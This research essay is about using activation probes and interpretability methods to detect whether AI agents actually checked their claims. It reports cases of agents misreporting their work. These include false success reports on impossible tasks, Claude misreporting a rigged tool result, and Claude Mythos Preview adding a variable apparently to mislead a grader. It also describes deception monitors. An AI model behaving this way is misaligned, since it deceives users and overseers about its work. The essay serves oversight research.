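Researchers have trained most truth probes on single sentences, but whether an agent has checked a claim depends on what it did over many steps. Several 2026 studies examine a model's activations while it calls tools or reports on its work. No published study seems to have trained a probe on claims labeled "checked" and "unchecked", so what these studies show about checking depends on the labels they used instead.

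### Probes for wrong tool calls

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained small classifiers to spot wrong tool calls. They took conversations with a known correct call, removed that call, and had a model make its own. They counted the model's call as wrong if its function or arguments differed from the removed call's. The classifiers used the model's final-layer activations at the function name, the arguments and the end of the call.

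The trained classifier was most accurate, at 86.4%, on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Approving every call would have scored about 76% on that model, and the classifier caught 53% of the wrong calls. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy was 74%, below the 83% that approving every call would have scored. Asking a model for the same call several times and comparing the answers was at least 93% accurate for all three models tested, but it takes several times as much computation.

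Healy and colleagues define wrong calls to include "tool bypass", in which a model makes up a tool's output instead of calling the tool. This is the error closest to a false report of checking. But they give no separate result for tool bypass, so the 86.4% doesn't show how well the classifier detects it.

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) collected tool calls from 18 open models and trained linear probes on the more accurate models, again using the labels "correct" and "incorrect". An automatic checker sorted the incorrect calls into six types, such as a missing parameter, an invented tool, or a plausible but wrong value. Most models' probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers, and the middle and late layers worked best. A simpler measure, based on the probability the model assigned to its own call, had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models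 with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion.

Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on three types of error and tested them on the other three, then did the reverse. In both cases, many probes still had an AUROC above 0.75, especially in the larger models. The probes therefore seem to detect something that different kinds of wrong call have in common. The researchers didn't alter the activations, so their results don't show whether the models use this information.

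Both studies evaluate a call before the tool has returned anything, and a correct call may not check the agent's claim. For example, the command that runs a test suite can be correct even if the tests never call `load_all`. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites work that reads the activations even earlier, showing that a linear probe can detect whether a question requires a tool before the model starts to answer, but this does not establish whether the model has made a check.

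### Probes for overstated reports

The closest existing work is a probe that predicts whether an agent's final report will claim more than the agent achieved. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on three open models tasks such as reading a file and answering questions about it, and collected 3,210 usable runs. They made some tasks impossible by breaking the file reader, supplying an irrelevant file or asking for a download that didn't exist. They labeled a run unfaithful if the agent could not complete the task as required but its report implied that it had. Runs that succeeded and runs that admitted failure both counted as faithful.

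The probe combines activations from the first step, the last few steps and the moment just before the report. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the better of two language models that read the text of the run, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models are old by late-2026 standards and, unlike the probe, had no labeled examples to learn from. A stronger reader such as FaithDetector might well match the probe.

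The probe could also have scored well by recognizing the impossible tasks, because all 940 unfaithful runs came from them. Judging from the published counts, a probe that did only this would have an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.82. The actual scores are higher, so the probe must also separate false reports from honest ones within the impossible tasks. Its AUROC on those tasks was at least 0.75 to 0.83 if the test data had the same mix of tasks.

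Even that could partly come from recognizing the kind of task, since agents overstated their success in 34% of the runs with a decoy file and 72% of those with a blocked download. Leaving out the first step, when the agent had not yet done anything, lowered the AUROC in all three models. Leaving out the steps just before the report, where an agent would have checked its work, lowered it slightly in one model and raised it slightly in the other two. The activations just before the report can still carry information from those steps, but the result gives little evidence that the probe tracks individual checks.

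The labels also combine what an agent did with what it said. An agent that failed to read a file and said so gets the same label as one that read the file. A checking signal would have to separate these two agents, and group the one that admitted failure with an agent that failed and lied about it.

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to trigger a written warning for the agent to review its evidence. When the prompt included an instruction not to give up, the warning cut the share of unfaithful reports from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B. This is a large practical benefit, but it doesn't show that the agent uses the state that the probe detects, because an agent could respond to the warning by rereading the record.

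*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) used a probe just before the agent's report to predict whether the report would be false. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.745 in comparisons within the same model and type of task, but overall it did not beat methods that read the text. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the activations of a different model as it read the agents' finished transcripts. Such a probe may be a good monitor, but it can only detect what is in the transcript, so it can't reveal a private signal in the agent that did the work. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) also planned to analyze activations, but the agent never hid a failure in a pilot of 36 runs on impossible tasks, so there were no examples of concealment to analyze.

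### Turning activations into text

A probe can find only a property that someone has chosen and labeled. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that needs no such labels. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, so those descriptions should contain much of the information in the activation.

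The researchers applied this to a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to it. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. Features for "ends in 91", active while Claude read the problem, contributed more to its answer than a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

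Claude had made a real check here, since the tool's result could contradict its answer and did, but the check had no effect on the answer. The descriptions mentioned incorrectness and deception only at the number Claude misreported, and the researchers think Claude was registering the discrepancy at that point rather than planning to deceive. This is good evidence about where one answer came from, but it doesn't show that Claude has a general state for claims it has checked.

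Another example fits the idea that a model can override what it knows about its own work. Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable called `No_macro_used`, set to true. The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although Claude's written output did not mention this.

However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has read, and claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify than claims about that text. The method also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), so using it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

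Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes monitoring internal features during training. The company chose features for concepts including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behavior and distress, and reviewed transcripts in which a feature was unusually active. The card does not name checking as one of these concepts. A deception feature could be active when an agent lies about a test, but probably not when the agent mistakes an irrelevant test for a relevant one.

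### When the tool's wording hides what it did

An agent can also run a check that establishes nothing because the tool's output is misleading. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. One tool returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", but the archive had 4,772 documents for the year 1920. Neither an agent nor a second model verifying its answer could have learned from the output that there were more documents.

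Jeffries compared such outputs with versions that stated what was missing, such as "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". Three language models then judged whether the output supported a fixed false answer. The experiment covered four kinds of defect, including overstating how much the tool had searched, hiding a limit on the number of results, and presenting estimates as exact. For each of these three, the models accepted the false answer 30 out of 30 times with the misleading wording and 0 out of 30 times with the clear wording.

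The verifiers were mostly doing what Jeffries had asked. "The archive contains exactly 20 documents" does seem to follow from "Found 20 document(s)". In a further test with 46 false answers that agents had written, Jeffries varied both the question and the evidence:

| Question to the verifier | Accepted, tool output only | Accepted, with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
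| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Clear wording helped little with the fourth kind of defect, which left it unclear whether a number identified a document or a scanned page. Labeling the number reduced false acceptances from 18 to 14 out of 30, and agents still used document numbers as page numbers 94% of the time. The clear versions also sometimes told the model how to handle the missing information, so the improvement may not come from the added facts alone.

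These results imply that an internal signal can at best track whether a check bore on a claim as far as the context shows. Suppose two tools print exactly the same text, but only one searched the whole archive. A model that reads either output in the same context will have the same activations, so no probe could tell the two cases apart.

### Trajectories that differ only in the check

A direct test would compare trajectories that end in the same claim and differ only in what the agent did to check it. Take the claim that version 3 of the library removed `load_all`, and suppose it is true in every trajectory. The agent recalls it from memory at the start of each one, so its provenance is also the same. The agent then does one of these things before repeating the claim:

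- It searches the source code of versions 2 and 3 for the function.
- It opens the license files of both versions, which say nothing about functions.
- It runs a test suite that never calls `load_all`, and the tests pass.
- It searches both versions, but the search times out.
- It searches both versions, and then someone replaces the version 3 source with a newer build.
- It asks a subagent, which searches both versions and reports the result.

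Only the first agent has checked the claim itself and still has a current result. Yang and colleagues, who studied unfaithful work reports, suggest questions for users to ask before accepting a report, including which outcome and conditions the agent's work has established and whether the evidence belongs to the right version. These questions would also help with labeling. The subagent case needs its own label because the subagent has checked the claim but the main agent has only read about it.

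Confidence is the hardest property to hold fixed because a successful search normally makes an agent more confident. The researchers could copy each trajectory just before the final claim, ask the model in the copy how likely the claim is to be true, and keep only sets in which all the answers are within two percentage points of each other. This filter would favor claims the model was already sure of. Stated confidence can also differ from internal confidence, so they should train another probe to predict whether answers are correct and confirm that it can't separate the trajectories.

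The trajectories should also have similar lengths, tools and wording. Otherwise, a probe could succeed by detecting the word "passed". A stronger precaution is to have the agent make two claims in each trajectory, one about `load_all` and one about another removed function, `save_all`. The agent searches for `load_all` in half the trajectories and for `save_all` in the other half, so every trajectory contains one successful check and one unchecked claim. The probe then has to connect the check to the right claim, so a state that marked only that some check had happened would give an AUROC of 0.5.

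The agent should write the final claims itself, because if someone else wrote them, the activations might reflect whether the agent had intended the words. The researchers would read the activations at the end of each claim, before the agent adds anything about having verified it. They would train the probe on some libraries and tools and test it on different ones, as well as on tasks with documents and arithmetic.

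A further control for the checking test would replace the tool output with output from an unrelated trajectory, to show how much of the probe's score depends on the check itself. If all of it does, the AUROC should fall close to 0.5. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports similar controls for a probe of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The probe's AUROC was 0.962 with the original premises, 0.817 with no premises and 0.828 with premises from another problem, so much of the score evidently came from the conclusion alone.

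### Hiding the check from the agent

When the tool calls are visible, a good text-only reader will usually see that the agent searched for `load_all`. On easy cases, a probe could at best match that reader. The researchers would have to remove the tool calls and their output from the context to find out whether the model stores its own record of the search.

Deleting the text is not enough, because when a harness deletes old messages, the model normally processes the remaining text again from that point. If the remaining text is the same in every trajectory, the activations are too, and any internal trace of the check is gone. The probe must then score 0.5, so this version is useful for finding errors in the setup. If the remaining text differs, perhaps because the agent wrote more confidently after a real search, a text-only reader could use the same clues.

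A better method is to hide the check without reprocessing what came after it. Suppose the agent writes the same neutral sentence after each check, such as "I will now write the summary." The keys and values the model caches for that sentence could contain information about the check. The researchers would then block all later tokens from attending to the tool calls and output, but keep the cached entries for the neutral sentence. They would also make the hidden part the same length in every trajectory, so that the model can't infer anything about the check from its length.

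Here is how one matched set might look. **All the numbers are invented.** The probe scores each claim from 0 to 1, where 1 means "checked".

| What the agent did | Stated confidence | Score with the check visible | Score with the check hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched both versions | 96% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Opened the license files | 96% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Ran the irrelevant tests | 97% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
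| Searched, but the search timed out | 95% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Searched, then the source changed | 96% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Read a subagent's report of a search | 96% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

We can leave out the subagent and compare the checked claim with the four unchecked ones. With the check visible, the probe ranks the checked claim above all four, for an AUROC of 1. If a text-only reader does the same, the probe gives no information beyond the transcript. With the check hidden, the probe ranks the checked claim above three of the four, for an AUROC of 0.75. The remaining text is identical, so a text-only reader would have to guess and would score 0.5. The probe's higher score would mean that it had picked up information missing from the visible transcript.

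The probe's one error is to score the outdated check above the current one, so the hidden state would have recorded that a search happened but would not have updated when the source changed. An agent relying on that state could make the same mistake as in Claude's babysitting recaps. One set proves very little, and a real study would need hundreds. It would compare scores only within each set, so that the probe couldn't gain from recognizing the library or task.

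The visible version is still worth running on harder cases, such as a test suite that may or may not reach the function indirectly. Those runs should compare the probe with a strong language model, a classifier trained on the same labeled transcripts, and a probe on another model that reads them, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. If the probe on the other model does as well, the agent's own activations offer no advantage.

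### Changing the signal

If the probe passes these tests, the researchers can use activation patching to see whether the state it detects affects the agent's reports. They would take a trajectory in which the agent opened only the license files, replace the part of its activations along the probe's direction with that from the trajectory in which it searched the source, and let the agent finish its report. They would also do the reverse, copying the unchecked state into the trajectory with the search.

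An intervention can change a model's report without making it correct, so the test would need to count corrected reports as well as changed ones. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) tried to correct models that called a tool when they should have said they couldn't answer, or made similar mistakes. In one Qwen model, their intervention moved 59.8% of the targeted errors to a different decision, but only 43.7% to the right one. In another model, it produced 55 more correct decisions overall but made 52 of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to incorrect. They also found that the layers where a probe could read a decision were not always the ones where an intervention could change it.

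The researchers should therefore sort the reports by how they describe the claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 unpatched reports describe it as verified by the agent, 70 describe it as unverified, and 10 hedge or drop it. After patching, the counts are 65, 20 and 15. The patch mainly changes whether the agent reports having checked, which is the effect a checking signal should have, and it rarely adds hedging. A confidence signal might make the agent hedge more. Pushes of the same size in random directions, which Li and Li also used as a control, should barely change the counts.

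The researchers should patch with the check visible as well as hidden, to see whether the agent follows the patched state or a transcript that contradicts it. If a patch works only when the check is hidden, the agent probably relies on the signal only when the transcript doesn't show the check.

### What each explanation predicts

To separate the three explanations for false reports, the test also has to vary the pressure to succeed. Xu and colleagues' prompts would be a good start. Their Qwen3-8B agents gave unfaithful reports in 80.9% of impossible tasks when told not to give up, but only 33.1% when told to report their limitations. The table gives invented results for trajectories with the check hidden, under a neutral prompt and one that pushes for success.

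| Invented result | No checking signal | Idle signal | Overridden signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUROC | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unchecked claims reported as verified, neutral prompt | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| The same after patching in the checked state | 41% | 41% | 65% |
| Unchecked claims reported as verified, pressure prompt | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the model has no checking signal, the probe fails. If it has a signal that doesn't affect its reports, the probe succeeds, but patching the signal doesn't change the reports. If the signal is overridden, it controls the reports under the neutral prompt, but under pressure the model makes more false reports even though the probe's score for unchecked claims stays low.

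If the pressure prompt also raised the probe's score, none of the three explanations would fit well. The agent would then represent an unchecked claim as checked, so its false report would be closer to a mistaken memory than to a lie. Developers would have to correct the signal, because training the agent to report it faithfully would only make the false reports more consistent.

Evidence against a signal would be weaker than evidence for one, because a linear probe or a patch at a single site can miss a signal that exists. It would therefore be difficult to show that a signal is idle. The researchers would need to patch several layers and positions together, and show that the same method can change the agent's reports about something else it did, such as which file it opened.

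Artificial trajectories are cleaner than real ones, so a probe that succeeds on them should also be tested on ordinary agent work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a source of examples. The agents it tested left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and between 59% and 96% of the reports on those runs were misleading, depending on the model. Researchers could use a log of opened files to identify which ones an agent had read, without judging its intentions. An agent that never opened a file cannot have checked its claims by reading it, though reading a file does not always amount to checking those claims. Outside researchers would have to collect new runs with open models, since reading and patching activations requires access to a model's internals.
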